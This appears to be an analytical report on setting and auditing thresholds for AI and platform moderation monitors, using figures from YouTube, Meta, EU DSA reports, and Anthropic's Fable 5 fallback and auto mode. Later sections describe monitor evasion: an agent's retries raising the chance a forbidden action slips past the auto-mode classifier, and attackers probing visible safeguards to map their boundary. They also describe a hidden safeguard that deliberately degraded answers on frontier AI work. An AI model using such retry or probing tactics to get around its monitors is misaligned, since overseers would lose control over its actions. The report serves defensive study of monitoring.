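Harmful exchanges caught, out of 100

100 |                                  B           A
 95 |                       B          A
 90 |               B       A
 85 |
 80 |
 75 |   B           A
 70 |
 65 |
 60 |
 55 |
 50 |   A
    +----------------------------------------------------
       100        1,000   5,000     40,000      400,000

       Harmless exchanges flagged per day
```

The operator moves from one A to another by changing the threshold, and from the As to the Bs by replacing the classifier. Engineers call the curve through each set of points a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

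With a cost ratio of 10,000, the best setting for classifier A catches 96 harmful exchanges and flags 40,000 harmless ones. At the same cost ratio, the best setting for classifier B also catches 96 but flags only 5,000 harmless exchanges, an eighth as many. So when a company announces fewer false positives, readers also need to know how its misses changed. If misses rose, the company may only have moved the threshold. If they fell or stayed the same, the classifier probably improved, unless the company also narrowed its rules or the traffic changed.

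### YouTube in the spring of 2020

YouTube's software normally flags videos for people to check, and every quarter those reviewers clear millions that break no rules. When the pandemic kept many reviewers at home in early 2020, YouTube could either remove only as much as the remaining reviewers could check, in effect a daily cap, or let the software remove videos without review and accept more mistakes. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose to over-enforce. It accepted even lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, where removals more than tripled.

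Overall removals rose from 6.1 million videos in the first quarter, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, to 11.4 million in the second. Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that software had first detected 95% of the removed videos. The appeal totals below come from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and the success rates from YouTube:

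| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated on appeal | about 40,000 | 161,000 |
| Reinstated videos as a share of removals | about 0.7% | about 1.4% |

This fits the theory, which predicts that when an operator loosens a threshold, the extra flags are less likely to be right than the flags it was already making. Suppose that in both quarters one in ten wronged uploaders appealed, and that all of those appeals succeeded. Then about 7% of removals in the first quarter would have been wrong, compared with about 23% of the 5.3 million additional removals in the second quarter.

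The one-in-ten figure is invented, and the true share may have changed between the quarters. YouTube stopped giving strikes for most removals that no person had reviewed, so uploaders had less reason to appeal, which would hide some of the new mistakes. It also assigned more staff to appeals, and they may have reversed more removals only because they had time to review them properly.

YouTube removed a second check rather than changing a score threshold, but the effect on uploaders was similar. We can't judge from its figures whether the choice was right, because it published no estimate of how many harmful videos would have stayed up under the cautious option. Without that estimate, nobody can calculate how many wrongful removals it accepted for each harmful video it caught.

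### Meta since January 2025

In January 2025, by contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would focus its filters on illegal and severe violations and require much higher confidence before removing anything. It would wait for somebody to report milder violations before acting on them. Zuckerberg acknowledged that this meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff".

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024 one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, at a time when Meta was removing millions of items a day. That leaves out its actions against large spam attacks. Meta reports harm as prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to content that breaks its rules. Violent and graphic content on Facebook changed the most:

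| Period | Wrongful removals | Prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 10% to 20% of removals (December) | 0.06–0.07% |
| January to March 2025 | US mistakes down by half | about 0.09% |
| April to June 2025 | US mistakes down by more than 75% | increased |
| July to September 2025 | under 10% of removals on Facebook, under 13% on Instagram | 0.19–0.20% |
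| October to December 2025 | steady, apart from a brief bug | 0.15–0.16% |
| April to June 2026 | about 9% on Facebook, about 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% |

Mistakes clearly fell, but partly because Meta removed less. Halving removals would halve mistakes even if accuracy didn't change. The share of removals that were wrong seems to have fallen much less than the number of mistakes in the United States, which dropped 75%, though the comparison is loose because the later percentages are global.

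The prevalence of violent content has roughly tripled since Meta made the change, but the change did not cause all of the increase. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) directly attributes that quarter's rise to the effort to reduce mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the next rise mostly to new training for the reviewers who label the samples, which would raise the measured figure even if users saw no more violent content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), adjustments to automatic detection then brought prevalence down, and the company was about to start using AI to help measure it. Meta attributes the latest rise to real-world events. Because the measuring method has changed so often, it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from the higher thresholds.

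Meta reported little change in most other categories. The prevalence of bullying on Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% of views in the first quarter of 2025. However, Meta counts only bullying that a reviewer can recognise without knowing the context, which excludes much of what makes bullying hurtful. Prevalence also covers only content that breaks Meta's current rules, so it excludes anything the company decides to allow. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Both findings could be right, because the number of hateful comments can rise quickly without much effect on the share of views if few people see each one.

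Meta also improved its classifiers while it was raising thresholds. It audited its automated systems, turned off those that made too many mistakes, and gave others more information to work with. These changes may explain why mistakes fell so much with only small reported increases in most kinds of harm. Better classifiers seem even more likely to explain a later result. Between the end of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, while Meta's overall precision stayed at around 91%. Meta attributes the fall to large language models that found material its older systems had missed.

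In November 2026, Meta said that its newest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers while finding 10% more violations. But Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and often take down posts that should stay up. A system can be better on average and still be worse for people who write in, for example, Swahili, which is a good reason to measure errors separately for each language.

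The two companies' experiences support the theory about how errors change. Wrongful removals rose when YouTube loosened its checks and fell when Meta tightened its checks, though Meta also saw at least some increase in harm. Neither company published the cost ratio behind its decision, so outsiders can't judge whether it chose well by its own standards.

### Choosing and recording a threshold

A single threshold for everything would treat a request about nerve gas like one about a copyrighted song. An operator can set one for each category of harm as follows:

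1. Define the category narrowly enough that its misses have roughly similar costs. If the monitor can tell two kinds of request apart and their costs differ a lot, they should be separate categories.
2. Estimate the base rate, and measure how many harmless items each possible threshold would flag and how many harmful ones it would catch.
3. Write down a low, a middle and a high estimate of how much worse a miss is than a false positive. Count the costs to users and bystanders as well as the operator's own, and reduce the cost of a miss if people could easily get the same help elsewhere.
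4. Find the best threshold for each estimate. If all three give the same answer, the uncertainty doesn't matter. If they don't, a named person should choose and explain why.
5. Check what the chosen threshold does to the group it affects most, such as biologists, and whether there are enough reviewers to handle the flags. If there aren't, the operator needs a higher threshold, more reviewers or a response that doesn't require them.
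6. Record the decision and what would reopen it.

For the example service, the record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Category | Help with finding serious software vulnerabilities |
| Response to a flag | Withhold the answer |
| Estimated base rate | 1 in 100,000 |
| Cost of a miss compared with a false positive | 6,000 to 100,000 times, middle estimate 10,000 |
| Threshold | Loose, the best setting across the whole range |
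| Expected result per day | 40,000 harmless requests flagged, 96 of 100 harmful ones caught |
| Most affected group | Professional security testers |
| Reasons to reconsider | New classifier, a large change in the base rate, or a rival model that gives the same help |
| Decided by | Name and date |

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes a similar discipline for AI agents. For every rule, the designer has to declare its source, the exact condition that breaks it, when the system checks it, what happens after a breach, and the operating point, including the threshold. The designer also has to state the relative costs of false positives and misses. Besanson cautions that such a record doesn't make a system safe, because an auditor can only confirm that the system follows its rules, and the rules may be wrong. A cost ratio may also be wrong, but other people can dispute it once the operator has written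 it down.

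## How can a monitor's errors be measured once it is in use?

An operator can measure false positives fairly easily by having people judge a few hundred randomly chosen flags. Misses are much harder to measure because they are mixed in with millions of harmless exchanges that nobody reads. Large platforms in the EU now have to publish accuracy figures in a common format, but they calculate the figures so differently that readers can't safely compare them.

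### What blocking hides

When a monitor blocks a question about picking a lock, nobody learns whether a locksmith or a burglar asked it. Banks similarly learn which borrowers default, but not whether the applicants they rejected would have repaid. Misses often go undetected too, as with the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second ChatGPT account. Appeals don't supply the missing information, because they come only from people who choose to complain.

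Judges can decide whether a blocked request broke the written rule, but they can't tell whether allowing it would have led to harm. Their answers therefore show where the classifier misapplied the rule, but not whether the rule is too broad.

An operator could test the rule itself by letting a small random share of flagged items through and seeing what happens. This is reasonable for a spam filter but reckless when the flagged items could help someone make nerve gas. If the monitor watches AI agents, the operator can sometimes run the flagged action in an isolated copy of the project instead.

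### How many items to judge

The standard method is to audit a random sample of both flagged and unflagged traffic. The example service handles 10 million exchanges a day, and its monitor flags 5,000 harmless ones and 90 harmful ones. If judges read 400 of those flags and find 7 harmful, precision is probably between 0.7% and 3.6%, which is a wide range. But the operator already knows the total number of flags, so it can use the same 400 judgements to estimate the false positive rate at between about 0.049% and 0.051%.

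Outside testers don't know how many flags the monitor raises in ordinary use, and neither does a developer before launch. They have to run harmless items through the monitor and count the flags. If the false positive rate is *f*, the chance of seeing no flags among *n* harmless items is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives a simple rule:

highest plausible false positive rate (with 95% confidence) ≈ 3 / *n*

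A tester therefore needs about 6,000 harmless items, with no flags, to show that the rate is below 0.05%. A single flag raises the requirement to about 9,500. The tester should plan for more than 6,000, because a monitor with a true rate of 0.025% would get through 6,000 items without a flag only about 22% of the time. Small benchmarks can't support such claims. A result of no flags on NotInject's 339 harmless sentences shows only that a classifier's rate on similar sentences is probably below 0.9%.

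### Looking for misses

The same 6,000 judgements are almost useless for measuring misses. If judges read 6,000 unflagged exchanges and find nothing harmful, up to 0.05% of unflagged traffic, or about 5,000 exchanges a day, could still be harmful. The monitor catches 90 harmful exchanges a day, so it could still be missing 98% of the harm. To show that it misses no more than 10 a day, judges would have to read 3 million unflagged exchanges without finding a harmful one.

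Operators can do better by looking where misses are most likely. Using the classifier settings from the previous section, the 10 misses would fall into three score bands. The last column gives the number of misses that judges would find, on average, by reading 3,500 exchanges from each:

| Unflagged exchanges | Number per day | Misses among them | Misses found in 3,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 35,000 | 6 | 0.6 |
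| Lower scores | 360,000 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Lowest scores | 9.6 million | 1 | 0.0004 |
| All unflagged traffic | about 10 million | 10 | 0.0035 |

Reading exchanges just below the threshold finds about 170 times as many misses as reading unflagged traffic at random. The judges read a tenth of that band, so each miss they find counts as ten. In a month they would find about 18, which gives an estimate of 180 misses, or 6 a day. Without this correction, called reweighting, the operator would mistake the error rate in the riskiest band for the rate in all traffic.

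Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) combine the two ideas in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*. They divide items into groups, sample the likely errors in each group more often, and then reweight the results to correct for the uneven sampling. On a standard set of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 judgements chosen this way were as informative as about 900 random ones. Gains elsewhere were usually smaller. On a breast cancer dataset, the combined method did 1.65 times better than random sampling, while favouring likely errors without grouping the items did slightly worse than random.

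The rarest errors in their experiments affected 0.44% of items, whereas misses in the example affect about one unflagged exchange in a million. Score-based sampling also works badly when the classifier is confidently wrong. A jailbreak may get one of the lowest scores, and each exchange judged from that range would represent about 2,700 others. Judges would almost never find such a miss, and finding one would add about 2,700 misses to that day's estimate.

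Testers can estimate how often a live monitor misses harmful requests by planting test cases. They write harmful requests, including disguised ones, and run them through the monitor without letting the model answer. If the monitor catches 270 of 300, its miss rate on requests like these is probably between 7% and 14%. That estimate may not hold for real attacks, because attackers may think of something the testers didn't. But real examples can be scarce. When Anthropic tested auto mode, it had far fewer real examples of agents overreaching than synthetic data leaks.

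Audits also intrude on users' privacy. Reviewers would read 3,500 private exchanges a day that scored just below the threshold, nearly all of them harmless. An operator can have another AI model read them first, but a model with the same weaknesses as the classifier will miss the same harmful exchanges.

### Checking the scores

Operators who set thresholds by cost need calibrated scores. To check calibration, they sort judged exchanges into bands by score and compare each band's average score with the share that judges found harmful. An invented example:

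| Average score | Exchanges judged | Found harmful | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 21 | about 1% |
| 10% | 500 | 24 | about 5% |
| 50% | 200 | 58 | 29% |

This classifier's low scores are accurate, but its high scores are inflated. The operator can correct the high scores without retraining it by treating a score of 10% as 5% and a score of 50% as 29%.

A classifier can be well calibrated without being useful. On the example service, where 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, a classifier that gave every exchange that score would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones. Calibration also goes out of date. If harmful requests became 20 times as common and nothing else changed, exchanges scored at 1% would have about a 17% chance of being harmful.

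### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a way to choose a threshold that keeps an error rate below a target, even if the scores are badly calibrated. To limit false positives, an operator would:

1. Choose a target, such as flagging at most 5% of harmless items.
2. Collect harmless cases that resemble future traffic. A case can be a single item or a whole session.
3. Run the monitor on every case at each possible threshold, and record the share of each case that it wrongly flags, from 0 to 1.
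4. Pick the lowest threshold at which (total of those shares + 1) / (number of cases + 1) is no more than the target.

Adding 1 allows for the worst possible result on the next, unseen case. With 99 cases and a target of 5%, the shares can add up to at most 4. With fewer than 19 cases, no threshold can meet this target, however well the monitor does.

The method guarantees that the expected error on a new case is no higher than the target. For a target of 0.05%, it needs at least 1,999 harmless items, about a third of the 6,000 needed under the 3/*n* rule. The 3/*n* rule gives 95% confidence about one particular monitor. The conformal guarantee is weaker because it holds only on average over all the samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold with an error rate above the target.

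The guarantee also assumes that shuffling the new cases together with the old ones would not change the probabilities. Attackers break this assumption on purpose, so a guarantee about misses holds only for attacks like those in the sample.

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) found in *ConfGuard* that the assumption can also fail without an attacker. Their monitor protects an AI agent that schedules machine maintenance. Software uses the latest 30 cycles of a machine's sensor readings to predict how long it will last. If the prediction is too far above or below recent ones, the monitor passes the decision to a person.

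One monitor was meant to flag at most 5% of normal readings. When its threshold was set by treating each 30-cycle window as a separate case, one version flagged 14.0% of normal windows in continuous use on 100 simulated engines. For the worst-affected tenth of engines, it flagged about a third of windows or more.

Neighbouring windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent. The monitor also leaves flagged predictions out of its history, so after one false alarm it compares the next prediction with outdated ones and may flag that as well. Arunkumar and colleagues then recalibrated the monitor, counting each engine's whole history as one case, and it flagged 3.4%. Another version, which compares each prediction with the previous 30 instead of 5, flagged 2.7% with either calibration method, so the failure depends on the monitor's design.

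In simulations of engines that ran until they failed, fixing the threshold reduced false alarms from 9.8% to 3.3%. But it also increased the share of healthy readings that a hidden attacker could turn into a demand for immediate maintenance, from 7.6% to 12.3%.

Monitors of coding agents probably have the same problem, because when a monitor blocks an action, the agent tries something else, which the monitor then checks too. Their developers should calibrate on whole sessions rather than single actions. A target of 0.4%, the false positive rate Anthropic reports for auto mode, would need at least 249 sessions.

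### When the judges are wrong

All these methods assume that the judges are right. Suppose they wrongly call 1 in 1,000 harmless exchanges harmful. The daily sample of 3,500 would then contain, on average, three or four false misses and 0.6 real ones. This is the same base-rate problem that affects the classifier. It is fairly easy to fix, because only the few supposed misses need a second and third opinion.

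Some cases have no clear right answer, and even experts disagree about them, as ScopeJudge's security professionals did. An operator can report this disagreement as a range. If three judges read 400 flags and all agree that 6 are harmful and 360 are harmless, but split on the other 34, then precision is between 1.5% and 10%. A single figure would hide that most of the uncertainty comes from the rule for what counts as harmful.

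Changes in how judges work can also look like changes in the monitor, as when Meta retrained the people who label its samples.

### Errors that fall on particular groups

A random audit sample can easily miss a problem that affects one group. If biologists send 1 request in 1,000, a sample of 6,000 harmless requests contains about six of theirs, too few to show a pattern.

The operator has to sample each group separately. Under the 3/*n* rule, showing a false-positive rate below 0.05% in each of the EU's 24 official languages would take at least 144,000 harmless items. Judging 400 flags in each language takes only 9,600 judgements and is enough if the operator knows how much traffic each language has.

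Error rates are harder to measure by profession or dialect, because operators usually don't know who belongs to which group. The subject of a request is a reasonable stand-in for profession, so an audit could sample questions about proteins or software flaws. With dialects, a judge who doesn't know that a phrase is friendly in the writer's dialect may make the same mistake as the classifier, and the audit will then record the mistaken flag as correct. Judges who speak the dialect should check some of those decisions.

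### The EU's accuracy figures

The Digital Services Act already required platforms to report how accurate their automated moderation was, but each chose its own format. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template with fields for accuracy (the share of all decisions that are right), precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that are flagged). The largest platforms must break these figures down by official EU language. Where possible, providers should also describe how errors vary between groups, such as demographic ones.

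The first reports in this format were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the figures from eight platforms for the second half of 2025.

If a platform calculated all three figures from the same sample, they also reveal how much of that sample broke the rules:

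share that broke the rules = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The last column applies this formula to the published figures, so rounding makes it approximate:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of the sample that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
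| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |

Facebook's figures show why accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare. Its systems missed almost half of what they should have caught, yet their accuracy still rounded to 100% because nearly everything in the sample was harmless. On the example service, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate.

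TikTok's recall looks far better than Facebook's, but TikTok seems to have tested its systems on a collection in which almost everything broke the rules. The template's wording, recall "for automatically removed content", may have encouraged this. Recall also depends on what the system failed to remove, so nobody can calculate it from removed content alone.

Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall can't all come from one sample, because a system with that precision and recall would be at least 89% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy Snapchat reported. Snapchat may have averaged results from several systems. YouTube's reported recall of 0.15% would mean that its software misses nearly everything it should catch. That is hard to believe, because software first detected 95% of the videos YouTube removed in spring 2020. YouTube probably defines recall in an unusual way.

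The language figures are also incomplete. Only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 languages. X covered seven and Pinterest none, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. Snapchat said it generally doesn't track the language of posts.

### Two sets of books

Platforms also send the Commission a statement of reasons for each moderation decision, which goes into a public database. The database and the reports should therefore agree on how many actions a platform took. Trujillo and colleagues compared them for actions that platforms took on their own initiative under their terms of service:

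| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

These gaps make it impossible to turn an error rate into a number of mistakes. If YouTube's precision of 86.4% applied to all of these actions, the count in its report would imply about 4 million mistakes, while the count in the database would imply about 23,000.

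The platforms' reports and the database also differ on automation. Facebook and Instagram reported using automated moderation extensively, but didn't mark any decision in the database as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams at X handle the reports and the database, since X's reports were among the best and its database entries were the worst. Platforms published a second round of reports in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*.

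### What AI developers publish

Anthropic and OpenAI fill in the same EU templates. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the features that fall under the Act, and notes that the format doesn't always suit a service like Claude.ai. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* has two sentences on automated tools, and the data are in accompanying spreadsheets.

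AI companies' public summary pages mostly give counts. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026. Of Anthropic's 15,079 reports in the same period, 12,614 came from matching known images and 2,018 from a classifier looking for new ones. This breakdown is useful because a classifier judging a new image is more likely to be wrong than a match with a known one. But the counts don't show how many reports were mistaken.

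Anthropic's technical publications contain better measurements of individual monitors, and these include refusal rates on live traffic. But the company chooses what to measure and when to publish.

OpenAI will have to disclose more from January 2027, because the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). It will face independent audits, and approved researchers will be able to request internal data to study systemic risks and how well OpenAI reduces them. That might let outsiders draw their own audit samples, but the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, and it is unclear how far it covers ordinary chats. The template requires very large platforms, but not search engines, to report accuracy by language, so OpenAI won't have to report whether its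 monitors make more mistakes in Polish than in French.

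## What should happen when a monitor flags something?

The response to a flag should depend on how likely the flag is to be right and how much damage the response does if the flag is wrong. A warning does little damage, so a monitor can issue one on weak evidence. Closing an account or calling the police requires strong evidence, and a person should check that evidence first.

### Why mild responses allow lower thresholds

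A milder response makes false positives cheaper, which lowers the best threshold. Suppose each miss on the example service costs $5,000, and refusing a harmless request costs the user $5. A miss is then 1,000 times as bad as a false positive, and the medium setting is best. If the service sends flagged requests to a weaker model instead, and this costs a harmless user only 50 cents, the ratio rises to 10,000 and the loose setting is best:

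| Response | Best setting | Harmless requests flagged per day | Total cost to harmless users | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Medium | 5,000 | $25,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Fallback | Loose | 40,000 | $20,000 | 96 of 100 |

Fallback interrupts eight times as many harmless requests, but those users lose less in total and the service catches six more harmful requests.

This only works if falling back to the weaker model prevents nearly as much harm as refusing. If the weaker model's answers still did a fifth of the harm, falling back on 96 requests would prevent only as much harm as refusing 77. With these numbers, fallback beats refusal only if it prevents at least 93% of the harm.

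An operator with several responses available should compare each with the next milder one:

use the harsher response when *p* × extra harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × extra cost to a harmless user

Here *p* is the probability that the request is harmful. The costs and percentages in this example are invented, and each harmful request again does $5,000 of damage if nobody stops it:

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Share of harm prevented | Better than doing nothing when *p* exceeds | Better than the next milder response when *p* exceeds |
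|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | $0.50 | 95% | 1 in 9,500 | 1 in 9,500 |
| Refusal | $5 | 98% | 1 in 980 | 1 in 34 |
| Account ban | $500 | 99% | 1 in 11 | 10 in 11 |

An operator who can refuse a request should be about 91% sure the flag is correct before banning the user, because refusing already prevents most of the harm and the ban adds little. If the only alternative were to do nothing, a ban would seem worthwhile at about 9%. An operator who overlooks milder options will therefore ban far too many people.

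### From a log entry to a police report

Social media companies can choose from many responses. When a doctored video made the US politician Nancy Pelosi appear drunk in 2019, YouTube removed it, Twitter left it up, and Facebook kept it but warned people who tried to share it. *Content Moderation Remedies*, by the law professor Eric Goldman (2021), lists about three dozen such remedies, each of which at least one service has used.

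Goldman suggests milder remedies when a service suspects a violation but can't prove it. These remedies reduce wrongful removals, leave time for more facts to emerge, and give people less to gain from false reports. He compares them to a preliminary injunction, a court order that a judge issues before knowing who is right and that can take account of the harm to both sides.

Many of his remedies hide a post from other people, so they make little sense for a chatbot's answer, which usually has one reader. The table below lists the main options for AI monitors. Its last column is a rough guide. A worse possible harm justifies acting on weaker evidence.

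| Response | What a harmless user loses | Can the operator undo it? | How sure should the monitor be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Some privacy | Yes, by deleting the record | Slight suspicion |
| Warning | A few seconds | Nothing to undo, but people ignore frequent warnings | Slight suspicion, if warnings stay rare |
| Asking for confirmation | Seconds, or hours if nobody is there to answer | Yes | Some specific sign of risk |
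| Fallback | A somewhat better answer | Mostly, since the user can try again | Low probability of harm |
| Refusal | The answer, or a step in an agent's work | Partly, though the user loses time | Higher than for fallback |
| Human review | Privacy | No, a reviewer can't unread a conversation | High enough for reviewers to keep up |
| Account ban | Access, history and connected tools | Partly, because restoring access doesn't recover lost work | Very likely, after human review |
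| Police report | Possibly reputation and liberty | Hardly at all | Credible sign of serious harm, after trained staff read the whole conversation |

Even mild responses can change behaviour. Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, asks users to reconsider comments that look unkind. In early US tests that Goldman cites, one in five people who saw the reminder edited their comment.

Human review is mainly useful for deciding whether a harsher response is justified. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the example service flags 5,000 harmless exchanges and 90 harmful ones a day, so banning users on flags alone would be indefensible. Suppose a reviewer confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 2% of the harmless ones. About 46% of the confirmed flags would then be correct, which is still too few to justify a ban. A second, equally good reviewer would raise that to about 98%, but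 only if their mistakes were independent. That assumption is generous, since Meta's two-reviewer rule didn't keep the Colombian cartoon out of its image bank.

Goldman prefers acting against single items rather than whole accounts, because closing an account also takes away everything legitimate in it. For Belo, a customer of an AI provider, that meant losing 60 people's conversation histories and integrations.

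### Repeated flags

A common approach is to start with a mild response and get tougher if the user persists. Goldman takes this idea from the criminologist John Braithwaite, who thinks regulators should start with persuasion even when the stakes are high. Goldman points out that the approach fails with people who never planned to stay, or who can come back under another name, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did with a second ChatGPT account.

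Closing accounts after repeated flags can also punish people for a classifier's repeated errors. The biologist in the earlier example sends 20 harmless requests a day and has about five blocked. A rule that closed accounts after 20 flags would ban the biologist in about four days. Those flags all come from the same weakness in the classifier, so twenty are hardly better evidence of misuse than one.

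Repeated jailbreak attempts are more informative than a single flag because people rarely disguise requests repeatedly by accident, although safety researchers do so as part of their work. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in 2025 that the company "offboards" users who consistently try to jailbreak its models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

### The drawback of mild responses

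YouTube's Content ID is the largest example of a mild response to a flag. TorrentFreak reports that copyright owners chose to collect advertising money in over 90% of Content ID's 2.2 billion claims in 2024, so roughly 2 billion claims left the video up. If every claim had removed a video, YouTube could hardly have tolerated even a 1% error rate.

But a mild response can also make over-claiming easier. The claimant receives the money, and the uploader often loses too little to bother with a dispute, so a false claim can stand for years. Nobody has shown that owners make more false claims for this reason, but YouTube worries about misuse. It gave only 7,703 rightsholders access to Content ID in 2024, while more than 300,000 people used its public web form. As an example of misuse, it cites a news channel that uploaded NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover as its own. Content ID then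 made claims against everyone else who used the footage, including NASA.

AI developers don't usually profit from a false flag in this way, but they too hear fewer complaints when the response is mild. A developer that relies on complaints to choose its threshold will therefore set it too low. Audits should count a wrongful fallback as an error even if the user never noticed it.

### Fallback to a weaker model

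When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 or 5.1, Claude's apps normally rerun it on an Opus model. Biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, and requests about offensive cybersecurity go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label shows which model answered. If users turn off automatic switching, a flag pauses the conversation until they edit the request or choose another model.

Falling back to a weaker model is a particularly good response when that model is already public. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on tests where Fable 5's classifiers triggered. An attacker whose request falls back therefore gets roughly what they could have gotten from Opus directly. This prevents nearly all of the extra harm that releasing Fable 5 could cause while still giving honest users an answer, which is why Anthropic could launch with such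 a broad biology filter.

Fallback still has drawbacks. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger one. Switching back to Fable may not help, because the flagged request is still in the conversation. Anthropic also charges separately for the Opus answer. Software that uses Claude through Anthropic's programming interface gets no fallback unless its developer sets one up, so the same flag can lead to a slightly worse answer in the app and no answer elsewhere.

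### Deny, explain and retry

Auto mode is Claude Code's action gate. When it blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, usually the name of the rule, and looks for another way to do the task. The user gets a notification and can approve the blocked action from a list, which lets the agent retry it.

A retry can supply the evidence that the classifier lacked. Suppose an agent tries to delete a folder but identifies it only by a variable that stands for its location. The classifier blocks the command because the command doesn't show what would be deleted. If the agent retries with the full path, the classifier can evaluate the deletion properly. This false positive delays the agent by a few seconds.

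After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and asks the user whether to allow the blocked action. If the user approves it, auto mode resumes. A session that reaches either limit almost certainly has a persistent problem, because random errors would rarely be frequent enough to reach one. If auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions independently, twenty wrongful blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average, and three consecutive actions would all be wrongly blocked about once in 16 million times. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems, but the agent may also keep trying to do something it shouldn't.

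Retries also give a misguided agent more chances to get a forbidden action past the monitor. At Anthropic's published miss rate of 17%, an agent that tried three independent versions of the action would have a 43% chance of getting one through before the user was asked. The real chance is probably lower, because the versions would often resemble each other and Anthropic reports that Claude usually finds a safer route or asks permission. Asking the user, the final safeguard, adds limited protection because people approve nearly every prompt. In an unattended run, there may be nobody to ask, in which case the blocked action still doesn't run but the agent keeps working.

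The user can also clear many blocks by giving specific permission in the conversation. For example, permission to force-push (overwrite the project's shared history) must name the branch. Each permission normally covers one action.

Auto mode is designed never to approve some actions, even when the user agrees. The main example is sending code or secrets to an outside destination. To proceed, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Organisations can add their own absolute bans. Absolute bans make sense for leaks, which nobody can reverse, but they also make a wrong classification more disruptive.

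Anthropic chose a much milder response for text that may contain a prompt injection, adding a warning for the agent instead of removing the text. ProtectAI v2 would have stopped 69.1% of the tasks in Liu's test. With a detector that error-prone, a warning could allow most of those tasks to continue, but it would protect against an injection only if the agent heeded it.

### Silent responses

Fable 5 launched in June 2026 with one safeguard that users could not see. When the system detected work on frontier AI development, it still answered but deliberately made the answer less useful. The original system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, lists possible methods, including changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity and lightly retraining the model. Anthropic worried about helping other developers build dangerous systems without adequate safeguards.

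It expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic, the safeguard would have affected nearly a third of their requests. They probably sent more, which would make the share smaller, but the intervention was still large for the people it targeted.

There is a security reason to hide flags from users. An attacker who sees every flag can reword a request until the flags stop, and so learn where the boundary is. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards must withstand this sort of probing, and that building them well takes time. The company thought a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target and very few false positives, which would let it release the model sooner.

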